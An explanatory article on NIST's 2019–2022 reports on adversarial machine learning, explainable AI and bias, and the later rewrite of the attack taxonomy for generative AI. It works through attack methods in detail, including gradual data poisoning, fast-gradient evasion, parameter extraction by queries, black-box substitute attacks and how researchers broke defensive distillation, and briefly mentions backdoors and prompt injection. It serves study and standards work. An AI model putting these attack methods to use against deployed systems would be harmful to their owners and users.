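# NIST's reports on explainable AI, AI bias and adversarial machine learning, 2019–2022

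## What NIST is and why it began writing about AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's agency for measurement science and technical standards. Between 2019 and 2022 it published a series of reports on artificial intelligence (AI), covering deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, ways to explain those systems' decisions, and bias. The reports have no legal force, but American officials and companies adopted much of their vocabulary, in part because NIST used it in the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide released in January 2023.

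### A measurement agency that cannot regulate

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to repair "a second-rate measurement infrastructure" that trailed those of Britain and Germany (NIST, 2009). It took its present name in 1988 (IEEE, *NIST*). NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and much of its computing work involves making rival products comparable. Elham Tabassi, who then led NIST's AI programme, told a congressional subcommittee in autumn 2022 that this work went back to the 1960s, when the agency began to evaluate automated fingerprint identification (*Trustworthy AI*).

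The Text Retrieval Conference, which NIST started in 1992, is a good example of the method. NIST prepares shared collections of documents, and more than 250 groups have taken part. Because they all run their search software on the same documents, outsiders can check a group's claim that its software searches better. NIST also wrote standard test methods that help buyers compare emergency-response robots. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal work on AI standards, offers both as models for AI but notes that each covers a single domain.

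NIST uses "technical standard" to mean a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets common rules or characteristics for repeated use. In the United States, the private sector writes most standards. Federal agencies send experts and state their own needs, and they may later cite a finished standard in a purchase contract or incorporate it into a regulation. Buyers and regulators can thus make a voluntary standard binding. NIST cannot fine a company or order a product off the market, and Tabassi described it to Congress as a "non-regulatory agency". Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote to *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that their guidance creates no legal requirement and no "defense under any law", so following it would not legally protect an employer whose hiring program discriminates.

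A bill before the U.S. Congress (2026) would have NIST's director provide standards and guidelines for federal agencies' use of AI, consistent with the AI RMF. It would exempt national security systems.

### The order, the plan and the law

NIST's AI reports grew out of a White House initiative on national competitiveness. In *Executive Order 13859*, issued on 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump (2019) directed federal agencies to maintain American leadership in AI. One of the order's six objectives was for technical standards to "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors" and support public trust. Trump gave NIST 180 days to produce a plan for federal work on standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. The order defined AI only as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", so NIST had to write its own definition.

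NIST submitted the plan on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline. Its staff had published a request for information, held a workshop and taken comments on a draft. They sorted AI standards into nine areas, including terminology, metrics, safety and risk management, and noted whether each had standards available or still in development. Trustworthiness was the only area with no standards available. NIST named seven properties that trustworthiness standards should cover: accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. It judged that work on explainability and security in particular was at an early stage and needed research first.

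The plan therefore recommended research rather than standards. NIST reasoned that a standard issued too early can fix a poor technical solution in place, while one issued too late reaches companies that have already built around something else. Tabassi repeated the first point at an event covered by FedScoop, a news site on government technology, saying that developing standards too soon "can hinder AI innovations". An agency can use that argument to excuse almost any delay, but it was fairly strong in this case because NIST's usual method needs a score, and there was no agreed score for explainability. When NIST announced its draft on the subject in 2020, the engineer Jonathon Phillips, who co-wrote it, said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are". The agency could produce a common vocabulary in the meantime.

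The statutory mandate came later, when Congress overrode a presidential veto on 1 January 2021 to pass the annual defence authorisation act, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The act contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, whose provisions on NIST are now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code. Congress gave NIST two years to work with industry and other agencies on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, and it could not require anyone to use particular technology products. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to the press release in Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

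Congress also authorised $64 million for the work in fiscal year 2021, rising by about a tenth each year to $93.7 million in 2025. An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend, but the money needs a separate appropriation. A 2020 bill from Senator Cory Gardner would have given NIST far more, $250 million a year, for a national research programme, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech.

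NIST had already published its drafts on attacks and explanation and its study of face recognition when the law passed, but the law changed what this work covered. In the 2019 plan, NIST had put privacy and ethics under "non-technical" standards and doubted whether the science was ready for ethical provisions in standards. The plan's seven properties did not include "bias"; the closest was "objectivity". Congress put privacy, fairness, bias and ethics on the list of things to define, and made tests for bias in training data and applications part of NIST's mission. In 2022 Schwartz and colleagues gave a new list of characteristics that added privacy and the control of harmful bias and dropped objectivity.

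NIST's list of its instructions on AI, *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, includes two more from these years. An executive order of December 2020 set out principles for federal agencies' use of AI, and in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress told NIST to set up testbeds for AI systems.

### How NIST makes a report

Most of the AI documents are NIST Interagency or Internal Reports (NISTIRs). NIST defines this series as interim or final reports on work for outside sponsors, plus results "of transitory or limited interest". The bias report is a Special Publication (SP), part of a more varied series that includes conference proceedings, wall charts and detailed specifications. NIST publishes the standards that bind federal agencies as Federal Information Processing Standards, and none of the AI reports is one.

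The work usually starts with a review of published research. For *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), Tabassi, Burns and colleagues ran keyword searches and reviewed more than a dozen papers that survey the research on attacks. They kept the terms most common among those surveys. Where definitions differed, they preferred recent, general and widely used ones. Reviewers from two universities and from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, then read the text. This is a sensible way to settle a vocabulary, but a review of surveys will miss whatever the field has neglected, and the five main sources all date from 2018.

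A draft then goes out for public comment. The notice for NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019) allowed about seven weeks, until 16 December 2019. Comments can change a report substantially. Schwartz and colleagues had held a workshop and consulted experts before they published their draft on bias, but readers objected that bias in AI could not be discussed apart from American discrimination law, so the final version has a section on the legal context. After a final text appears, NIST permits errata updates to correct errors, but changes to the technical substance require a new edition. The bias report came out on 15 March 2022 and had its first corrections nine days later.

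Some drafts are never finalized. FedScoop at one point reported that a final version of the taxonomy would appear in late fall. In December 2020 NIST's NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre that had released the draft, was still reviewing comments. In March 2023 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) replaced it with a new draft.

| Publication | Date | Where the authors worked | Purpose | Final status |
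|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft NISTIR 8269 | October 2019 | Information Technology Laboratory; MITRE staff at the NCCoE | Common terms for attacks on learning systems | Draft only; NIST withdrew and replaced it on 8 March 2023 |
| NISTIR 8280 | December 2019 | Information Access Division | Measure how face recognition errors differ among demographic groups | Final |
| NISTIR 8367 | April 2021 | Information Technology Laboratory | Psychology of how people understand explanations | Final |
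| Draft NISTIR 8332 | 2021 | Visualization and Usability Group | Model of users' trust in AI | Draft only; NIST withdrew it on 4 January 2023 |
| NISTIR 8312 | Draft 2020, final September 2021 | Mainly Information Access Division | Principles for explainable AI | Final |
| SP 1270 | March 2022 | Information Technology Laboratory, including its Computer Security and Information Access Divisions; University of Maryland; the firm BNH.AI | Sources of bias and first guidance on managing it | Final, with corrections of 24 March 2022 |

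In draft NISTIR 8332, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, Stanton and Jensen (2021) argued that measuring a system's accuracy or reliability leaves out the person who decides whether to rely on it. They modelled that decision as an equation whose result is the trustworthiness the user perceives. NIST invited comments until 30 July 2021 and said it would review them all before publishing a final version. It never published one, and it withdrew the draft three weeks before the AI RMF came out. The agency's catalogue entry gives no reason for the withdrawal and lists no successor. The group went on to research how to measure users' trust, and NIST credits the earlier project as groundwork for that work.

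### The machine learning behind the reports

Schwartz and colleagues describe machine learning as programs that use data to learn patterns and apply them. For example, a program that receives a photograph of a road sign and reports which sign it is is called a classifier, because its answer always comes from a fixed list of categories. The program uses a long formula with adjustable numbers, called the model's parameters. An image classifier in 2019 commonly had millions of them. If $x$ is the photograph, $y$ is a type of sign and $\theta$ is all the parameters together, the formula gives a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each type, and the program reports the most probable one.

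Training is the search for good values of $\theta$. In supervised learning, the usual method for classifiers, every training photograph comes with its correct label. A loss function turns the model's error on one example into a single number, and a common choice is

$$L(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is now the correct label. If the photograph shows a stop sign and the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training software calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change of each parameter would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

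$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L.$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The software repeats this over many batches of examples until the loss stops falling by much.

Inference is the later stage, when the model processes new inputs and its parameters stay fixed. Tabassi and colleagues also call this stage "testing". They sort attacks by these two stages because tampering with training photographs changes the model itself, while putting a sticker on a real stop sign changes only its input. Their taxonomy refers to parameters and the loss function throughout without defining either, which suits the researchers it was mainly for but makes it hard to follow for the officials who later borrowed its terms.

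A language model is similar in some ways to the road-sign program, but its categories are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and there are usually tens of thousands of them or more. The model assigns each token a probability of coming next in a text, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The first and largest phase of training uses the same loss formula as above, with the token that actually came next as the correct label. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions.

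The two differ most in how people use and test them. A road-sign classifier does one job, and each photograph has one right answer, so a tester can count its mistakes. A general-purpose language model accepts any request someone can put into words, and most requests have many acceptable answers and too many bad ones to list in advance. The model also receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Developers can connect it to other software, so that its output sends an email or changes a file.

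NIST's early reports are mostly about older types of system. Tabassi and colleagues noted that most research on attacks concerned supervised learning, typically image classification. Their glossary includes generative models, which produce new data such as images or text, but describes them as tools attackers use to make deceptive inputs. General-purpose text generators were only just appearing. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early one, on 14 February 2019, the day the Federal Register published Trump's order.

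## The 2019 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

Tabassi and colleagues built Draft NISTIR 8269 on a procedure that NIST already used for ordinary computer security. Under SP 800-30, the agency's guide to risk assessment, an organisation identifies the threats it faces, its vulnerabilities, the harm that could follow and how likely that harm is. The draft turned three of these into the branches of its hierarchy, with threats becoming attacks, vulnerabilities becoming defences (or the lack of them), and harm becoming consequences.

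The taxonomy has no branch for the likelihood of an attack, because its authors expected risk to depend on where a model is used. Leaving likelihood out was probably right when so few attacks had happened outside research laboratories, but a security officer cannot use the taxonomy alone to decide which attack to guard against first. Treating a vulnerability as a missing defence is a bigger problem. A company that installs a defence from the list seems to have closed the gap even if the defence doesn't work, and at least two of the listed defences did not work.

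NIST did not define "adversarial machine learning" consistently. In the draft, the term covers the design of algorithms that resist attack, along with the study of attackers and the consequences of attacks. On the project's web page, NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence*, it covers only the attacker's side, which is extracting information about a system or learning to manipulate its inputs.

### Targets, and attacks on training

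*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by their target, their technique and the attacker's knowledge. The targets are the stages that data passes through in a system. In a car that reads road signs, the camera belongs to the "physical domain", the pixel values are the "digital representation", the classifier is the model, and the brakes are again in the physical domain. An attacker can put a sticker on the sign, alter the image file or change the classifier.

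The techniques for attacking the training stage are data access and poisoning. In a data access attack, the attacker obtains some or all of the training data and uses it to build a substitute model on which to test other attacks in private. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes what the model learns. Poisoning is indirect if the attacker can reach the data only before the developer processes it, for instance by planting mislabelled photographs on a website the developer will later copy. It is direct if the attacker can add examples to the finished training set, change the labels or inputs already in it, or tamper with the learning algorithm (logic corruption).

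An attacker may need only a small amount of poisoned data. Suppose a network monitor raises an alarm at any reading more than 10 units from the average of its training data. It has 90 normal readings that average 50, so the upper limit is 60. An attacker who adds 10 readings of exactly 60 raises the average to 51 and the limit to 61. If the monitor retrains regularly, the attacker can repeat this to raise the limit gradually without setting off the alarm. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early version of one of the draft's main sources, reported that gradual attacks like this were already common against spam filters and intrusion detectors.

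The draft has no entry for backdoors, a form of poisoning that leaves a model accurate except when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The closest term in its glossary is "error-specific" poisoning, which aims to cause particular mistakes.

### An evasion attack worked by hand

In an evasion attack, the parameters stay fixed and the attacker changes the photograph to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

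$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

This gradient is taken with respect to the numbers in the input, not the parameters. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each number, up or down, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any one number may change.

Take a classifier that computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$ from three brightness readings between 0 and 1. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "something else". Its weights are $w = (2, -1, 3)$, its bias is $b = -0.6$, and the camera supplies $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2)$ from a real stop sign:

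$$s = 2(0.5) - 1(0.4) + 3(0.2) - 0.6 = 0.6.$$

The classifier is right. To find the attack, convert the score into a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which is about 0.65 here, and use the loss $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the input is $-(1-p)\,w$. Since $1-p$ is always positive, the signs are simply the opposite of the weights' signs: $(-1, +1, -1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the attacker lowers the first and third readings and raises the second:

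$$x' = (0.35,\ 0.55,\ 0.05), \qquad s' = 0.70 - 0.55 + 0.15 - 0.6 = -0.3.$$

The label flips because the score fell by 0.9, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes ($0.15 \times 6$). Any $\varepsilon$ above 0.1 would have been enough. Random interference of the same size would usually fail, because only this one of the eight ways to move three readings up or down by 0.15 makes the score negative.

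Images are far easier to attack than this example because they contain thousands of numbers. If an input has $n$ numbers and the average size of a weight is $m$, the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so a larger image needs a smaller change to each number for the same shift. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images attacked with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits.

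For a linear model, the method finds the most damaging change possible within the limit, and for a deep network it finds an approximation that is often good enough. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey by Akhtar and Mian and another of the draft's main sources, cites error rates of 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

It is less clear why the attack works so well on deep networks. Goodfellow's team argued that these networks behave almost linearly around each input, and the draft's glossary has an entry for this "linearity hypothesis". Two months before the draft came out, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption. It found that the path from an ordinary image to its attacked version had more bends than a path in a random direction, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.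 So the arithmetic above fully explains the attack only for linear models.

The draft also covers slower methods. L-BFGS, the earliest, searches for a very small change that produces a chosen wrong label. JSMA alters a few influential inputs step by step, which gives the attacker finer control but takes more computing. On the example classifier, an attacker using JSMA could lower the first reading from 0.5 to just under 0.2 and leave the other two alone. Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways, so this may or may not count as smaller than moving all three readings by 0.15. Attackers who cannot compute gradients have other options, but these typically need the model's confidence values.

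### Oracle attacks and the attacker's knowledge

In an oracle attack, the attacker sends inputs to a model through the programming interface that a company offers its customers and studies the outputs. The taxonomy lists extraction, inversion and membership inference as oracle attacks.

Extraction recovers the model's parameters or structure. If the example classifier returned its score, four queries would be enough to recover its parameters. The input $(0,0,0)$ gives −0.6, which is the bias. The input $(1,0,0)$ gives 1.4, so the first weight must be 2, and two more queries give the other weights, −1 and 3. A deep network has millions of parameters, which can't be recovered this simply.

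In an inversion attack, someone reconstructs data used to train a model, which may include personal information. In a membership inference attack, someone finds out only whether a particular record was in the training set. This works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The draft describes membership inference inconsistently, in one passage as finding out whether a record belongs to "the same distribution" as the training data, and in another as finding out whether a person was in the dataset. These are very different findings. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, it is no secret that a given man resembles those patients, but showing that he was one of them is a serious breach of privacy.

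Often an attacker only wants a copy of a model that is good enough for developing attacks on the original. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers used commercial services from Amazon and Google to train two classifiers of handwritten digits, then attacked them as outsiders would. For each classifier, they started with 100 images, obtained labels for them from the service, and trained a simple substitute model on those labels. They used the substitute to generate more images to label, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, they used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute to create adversarial images, and sent these to the real classifier. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

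The experiment used a generous $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 and easy targets, but the same researchers also attacked a classifier they had trained themselves to recognize 43 types of road sign. Although their substitutes were only 60 to 71% accurate, 64 to 69% of the altered images still fooled the target at the same $\varepsilon$. An input that fools one model will often fool another, a property researchers call transferability.

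The draft's third way of describing attacks is by what the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, they have only pairs of inputs and outputs. In a gray-box attack, they have partial information, such as the model's architecture or its training data. In a white-box attack, they know everything. The separate gray-box category was useful because Papernot and colleagues had counted an attacker with just "some information" as white-box. But transferability complicates these distinctions, since, according to the draft, a black-box attacker can train a substitute model and then use it as a white box. What an attacker knows may therefore depend on how many queries they can make, so a company gains less than it might expect from keeping its model secret.

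### Why consequences became a separate dimension

Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attack, under the adversary's goals. Tabassi and colleagues made them a separate branch of the taxonomy because the outcome depends on the defences as well as the attack, and may differ from what the attacker wanted. Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that cars will read it as a speed limit, but one car's software rejects any image that looks too unlike its training data. That car gets no reading at all, so classifying the incident by the attacker's intent would record a wrong answer when the actual harm was an outage.

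The categories adapt the traditional computer security trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An integrity violation undermines the model's inferences, and the draft grades it by how specific the error is. In confidence reduction, the mildest grade, the model still labels a stop sign correctly but with a lower probability. In misclassification, it labels the stop sign as any other sign. In targeted misclassification, the attacker can make the model label any input as a chosen class, such as a speed limit sign. In source-target misclassification, the attacker makes the model give one specific input one specific label.

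An availability violation makes the model so slow, poor in quality or hard to reach that people can't use it. A confidentiality violation gives the attacker usable information about the model or its data. A privacy violation is a confidentiality violation in which that information is personal. The draft's main text extends privacy to anyone whose data the model handles, during training or later, but the glossary limits it to people in the training data, so it excludes a patient whose scan is given to a trained model.

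Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) adopted the taxonomy in *Odyssey*, a report on the security of systems that the US intelligence agencies might use. They worked at MITRE, as did four of the draft's five authors, so their choice is weak evidence of its wider appeal. They matched the taxonomy's list of consequences to the Common Weakness Enumeration, an established list of software weaknesses. Evasion, for example, corresponds to "hide activities" and an inversion attack to "read data". The match was fairly close, which supports the decision to borrow from ordinary security.

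The exercise also showed that the draft lists no technique for slowing a model down, even though it defines availability violations partly by speed. The closest entry in its glossary is poisoning that causes so many errors that the model becomes useless. Winder and colleagues added tampering with a model while it runs, and "sponge" attacks, which use inputs of normal size that take far more time or energy to process. Sponge attacks were new, so the draft could hardly have included them, but a blank space under "availability" might have prompted someone to ask about attacks of that kind.

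### The defences and their costs

The draft lists eleven defences and warns that defensive methods often slow a model down or make it less accurate. It describes specific drawbacks for only two of them, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption. The other entries in the last column of the table below follow from how the methods work.

| Defence | Used against | What the defender does | Cost or gap |
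|---|---|---|---|
| Data encryption | Data access | Locks the training data away from outsiders | Does not stop a poisoner who has legitimate access |
| Data sanitization | Poisoning | Removes training examples that raise the error rate | Misses poison that leaves the overall error rate alone |
| Robust statistics | Poisoning | Limits how far a few odd examples can move the model | May discount rare but genuine examples |
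| Ensemble methods | Evasion | Combines several classifiers | Several models to train and run |
| Feature squeezing | Evasion | Smooths the input to wash out small changes | Loses fine detail |
| Reformers | Evasion | Moves each input towards the nearest training example | Distorts unusual but genuine inputs |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference and inversion | Adds randomness to the training or the outputs | Lower accuracy |
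| Homomorphic encryption | Exposure of users' inputs | Runs the model on encrypted data | Slower, and allows only some kinds of arithmetic |

Differential privacy has an exact definition, which the draft gives only in words. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be a randomised training procedure. The procedure is differentially private with budget $\kappa$ if, for every set of possible results $S$,

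$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\kappa}\, P[M(D') \in S].$$

With a privacy budget of 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller budget requires more randomness, which reduces accuracy. According to the draft, differential privacy ensures that outputs do not reveal "any additional information" about an individual record. That is too strong, because the method only limits how much is revealed. Papernot and colleagues had correctly described it as a bound.

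The other three defences (gradient masking, defensive distillation and adversarial training) are the ones that researchers had tested hardest by 2019.

The draft describes gradient masking as a training method that keeps the model's sensitivity to its inputs low. This deprives the attacker of useful gradients. If the loss is almost flat around a photograph, the fast gradient sign method has no useful gradient to follow. But the photograph may be just as close as before to the boundary between two labels, so an equally small change could still switch the label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term for a fault in defences that resist attack only because their gradients are unusable.

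Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference, ICLR, had accepted that year, and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy under attack to between 0 and 9%, and broke the other in part, reducing its accuracy to 55%. Some of the defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step for which no gradient exists. For these, they ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but still pointed in a useful direction. Where a defence relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

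Defensive distillation trains two networks in turn. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is called the temperature and is normally 1. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, which makes its probabilities less extreme, and then trains the second to reproduce those probabilities. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1. The draft says the second network is smaller than the first, but in defensive distillation they have the same architecture.

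*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the defense and reported that, on one network, it raised the share of the input that an attacker had to change from 1.55% to 14.08%, while accuracy changed by less than 1.37 percentage points. This improvement turned out to come from the temperature. Suppose there are two labels and the second network learns to give one of them a probability of 0.9 at $T = 20$. The two scores must then differ by about 44. When the temperature returns to 1, the other label's probability drops to roughly $10^{-19}$, and the gradient almost vanishes.

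In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by scaling the scores back down and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the wrong label they wanted on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, they presented three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which succeeded on every image they tried.

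That was more than three years before NIST released its draft. Yet the glossary still says researchers have "found" distilled classifiers "more resilient to adversarial samples", and the reference list omits both these papers and the 2018 study of gradient masking. The list does include a 2019 guide to evaluating defences, by Carlini, Athalye and others, but the draft cites it only on attacks that need no gradients.

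The draft did give one warning, that an attacker's substitute model "does not mask gradients", so inputs crafted on it can fool the protected model. This is correct, and *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) had recently presented an attack based on the same idea. But the warning understates the problem. A reader could conclude that the defences hold as long as nobody can query the model freely, when Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had attacked protected models directly. A glossary should include failed methods, since people will come across the names, but the draft did not distinguish them from the rest.

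Adversarial training performed best. The defender generates attacked images during training, labels them correctly, and trains on them as well. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, one network's error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise instead barely helped, because noise rarely produces the damaging combination of changes. A later version uses stronger attacks that take many small steps, and it was one of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not depend on masked gradients. Its accuracy under attack was 47% on a set of small photographs, compared with 95% for an ordinary network that is not under attack. It is also hard to apply to large image collections, and it protects mainly against the type of change that the defender trained on. When NIST announced the final version of the draft's successor in 2024, it said that developers had no foolproof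 defence.

### The comments from Carnegie Mellon

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, works on machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2020, April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos published SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*. They thought the draft was a fair summary of the academic literature but wanted NIST to look beyond it.

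Their main argument was that a model can be secure only relative to a policy that states what its owner wants to protect. They imagined one model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a picture of each. A company uses it at a locked door to catch anyone who slips in behind an employee. A pharmacy uses it to measure queues, and has promised not to identify its customers. If the model fails to notice people in winter hats, the company has a security problem, while the pharmacy only has an inaccurate count. Saving pictures helps the company audit its door but breaks the pharmacy's promise.

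On this view, it does not matter whether the person in the hat meant any harm. The draft covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes a hat worn innocently, even when the door fails in exactly the same way. The example also shows that separating consequences from intent solved only part of the problem. The draft still describes consequences mostly by what happens to the model's output, so it uses the same term, "misclassification", for an error at the door and an error in the pharmacy.

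The SEI authors also noted that a working system uses more data than the draft covers. Operators keep benchmark data to check that a model still performs well. An attacker who corrupts this data could make a healthy model seem to be failing, so that its owner wastes money on retraining, or make a failing model seem healthy. They found no label in the taxonomy for the second case.

Many of their objections concerned the glossary, which has 104 entries and takes up more than half of the draft. It also needed more editing, since it defines gradient ascent as a way to find a minimum, when the method finds a maximum. SEI's larger complaint was that many definitions apply only to classifiers but are not labelled that way. Poisoning, for instance, "aims to increase the number of misclassified samples", a definition that excludes poisoning a program that sorts unlabelled data into groups. The glossary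 requires an adversarial example to contain a small, "worst-case" change, and its definition of an attack detector has the same limit. The reviewers asked whether the change had to be the worst possible. Real attacks suggest that it does not have to be small. Winder and colleagues describe how researchers got malware past Cylance, a detection product that uses machine learning, by adding strings of text to the file. Tumblr users got adult pictures past an automated filter by adding innocuous content to their posts.

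Finally, the draft used words such as "attack", "adversary" and "vulnerability" differently from NIST's own cybersecurity publications. One of those publications defines an adversary as someone without authorisation, which a defender can check, while the draft defines one as someone who intends harm, which a defender usually has to guess. Researchers at the SEI suggested that NIST map one vocabulary onto the other. NIST could defend the draft's usage as a deliberate choice for its main audience, machine learning researchers, but the draft was also meant to inform future standards, and the people who apply security standards in federal agencies already use NIST's other definitions.

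## How the attack taxonomy was rewritten for generative AI

In March 2023, NIST replaced the 2019 taxonomy with a draft that had a new number, NIST AI 100-2, and two new authors, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. NIST took comments on the draft for almost seven months. It published the first final edition on 4 January 2024 and the second on 24 March 2025.

Research on adversarial machine learning was growing quickly. A search of one preprint archive found more than 5,000 papers from 2021 and 2022, and by July 2024 the count since 2021 had passed 11,000. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a talk to a federal advisory board, Vassilev (2024) said that NIST would update the report every year and issue the next draft in mid-2024. NIST did not keep to that schedule, and in November 2026 its catalogue showed nothing later than the March 2025 edition by Oprea, Vassilev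 and their co-authors. NCCoE's project page presents the 2019 draft without mentioning that it was withdrawn, so anyone who starts there will learn terms that NIST has since dropped.

| | October 2019 draft | March 2023 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the authors worked | NIST; MITRE | NIST; Northeastern University | The same, plus the firm Robust Intelligence | NIST; Northeastern; Cisco; the US AI Safety Institute; the UK AI Security Institute |
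| Systems covered | Machine learning in general, mostly image classifiers | Machine learning in general, including language models | Predictive and generative AI, with a taxonomy for each | The same two, with a short section on agents |
| Attacker goals | No such branch; consequences for integrity, availability and confidentiality | Availability, integrity, privacy | The same, plus "abuse" for generative AI | The same, plus "misuse enablement" for generative AI |
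| Main attack classes | Data access, poisoning, evasion, oracle | Evasion, poisoning, privacy | Adds supply-chain attacks and direct and indirect prompt injection | Widens direct prompt injection to "direct prompting" |
| Defences | Eleven methods in their own branch, with few warnings | Discussed under each attack, with some limits | Discussed under each attack; none foolproof for prompts | Adds advice to design systems on the assumption that the model can fail |

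### What became of the 2019 terms

Much of the old vocabulary is still there, though NIST moved several terms to a different part of the scheme.

| 2019 term | In the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Poisoning, evasion, membership inference | Same names |
| White-box, gray-box, black-box | Same names |
| Testing (inference) stage | Deployment stage |
| Inversion | Data reconstruction |
| Confidentiality violation | Privacy compromise |
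| Defences | Mitigations |
| Logic corruption | Split between model poisoning and control of the source code |
| Oracle attack | No longer a class; "query access" is something an attacker has |
| Data access attack | No longer a class; treated as part of what the attacker knows |
| Consequences | Replaced by the attacker's goals |
| Four grades of integrity violation | No longer part of the classification |

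The newer scheme went back to classifying attacks by goal, dropping the 2019 draft's main innovation, which was to classify them by consequence. The car that rejects a doctored stop sign has now suffered an integrity attack, although the harm was an outage. Classifying by goal does have a practical advantage, because a technique's usual purpose is fairly stable, while nobody can list an attack's consequences in advance for every system.

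"Privacy" is now the top-level term rather than a part of confidentiality, so copying a company's model counts as a privacy compromise even if the model reveals nothing about any person. Oprea and Vassilev acknowledge in the 2025 edition that traditional security taxonomies more often use "confidentiality", but they follow the usage of machine learning researchers. The reviewers at Carnegie Mellon had complained about this kind of mismatch in 2020.

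The rewrite filled some gaps. It added separate classes for backdoors and for energy-latency attacks, which include sponge attacks. It also added property inference, which reveals something about a training set as a whole, such as the share of patients who belong to a particular group. The definition of a white-box attacker now covers one who knows what defences are in place, knowledge that researchers used to break defensive distillation.

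The taxonomy still excludes accidents, which involve no attacker, but this boundary is hard to keep. To show that evasion risks are "not just anecdotal", co-author Vassilev cited 736 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot since 2019, although his slides do not attribute any of them to an attacker.

### Why NIST split the taxonomy in two

Oprea and Vassilev's March 2023 draft discussed language models and the risk that they would leak personal data, but it placed all attacks in one diagram, which had no class for prompt injection. In January 2024, NIST divided the subject into predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content resembling its training data.

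The division depends on how a system is used as well as on its technology. A language model performs a predictive task when a company uses it to judge whether a customer's review is favourable. Several attacks, including data poisoning and membership inference, therefore appear under both headings. In the 2024 edition, Oprea and Vassilev listed evasion among the attacks that carry over to generative AI. A year later they dropped it from that list, but still described some attacks on language models as similar to evasion because both use gradients to search for a damaging input.

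The better reason for the split is that generative systems have longer supply chains. One company trains a large general-purpose model, called a foundation model, on text from much of the internet. A second may train it further for a particular job, and a third may connect it to a customer database. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something one of these companies gets from another.

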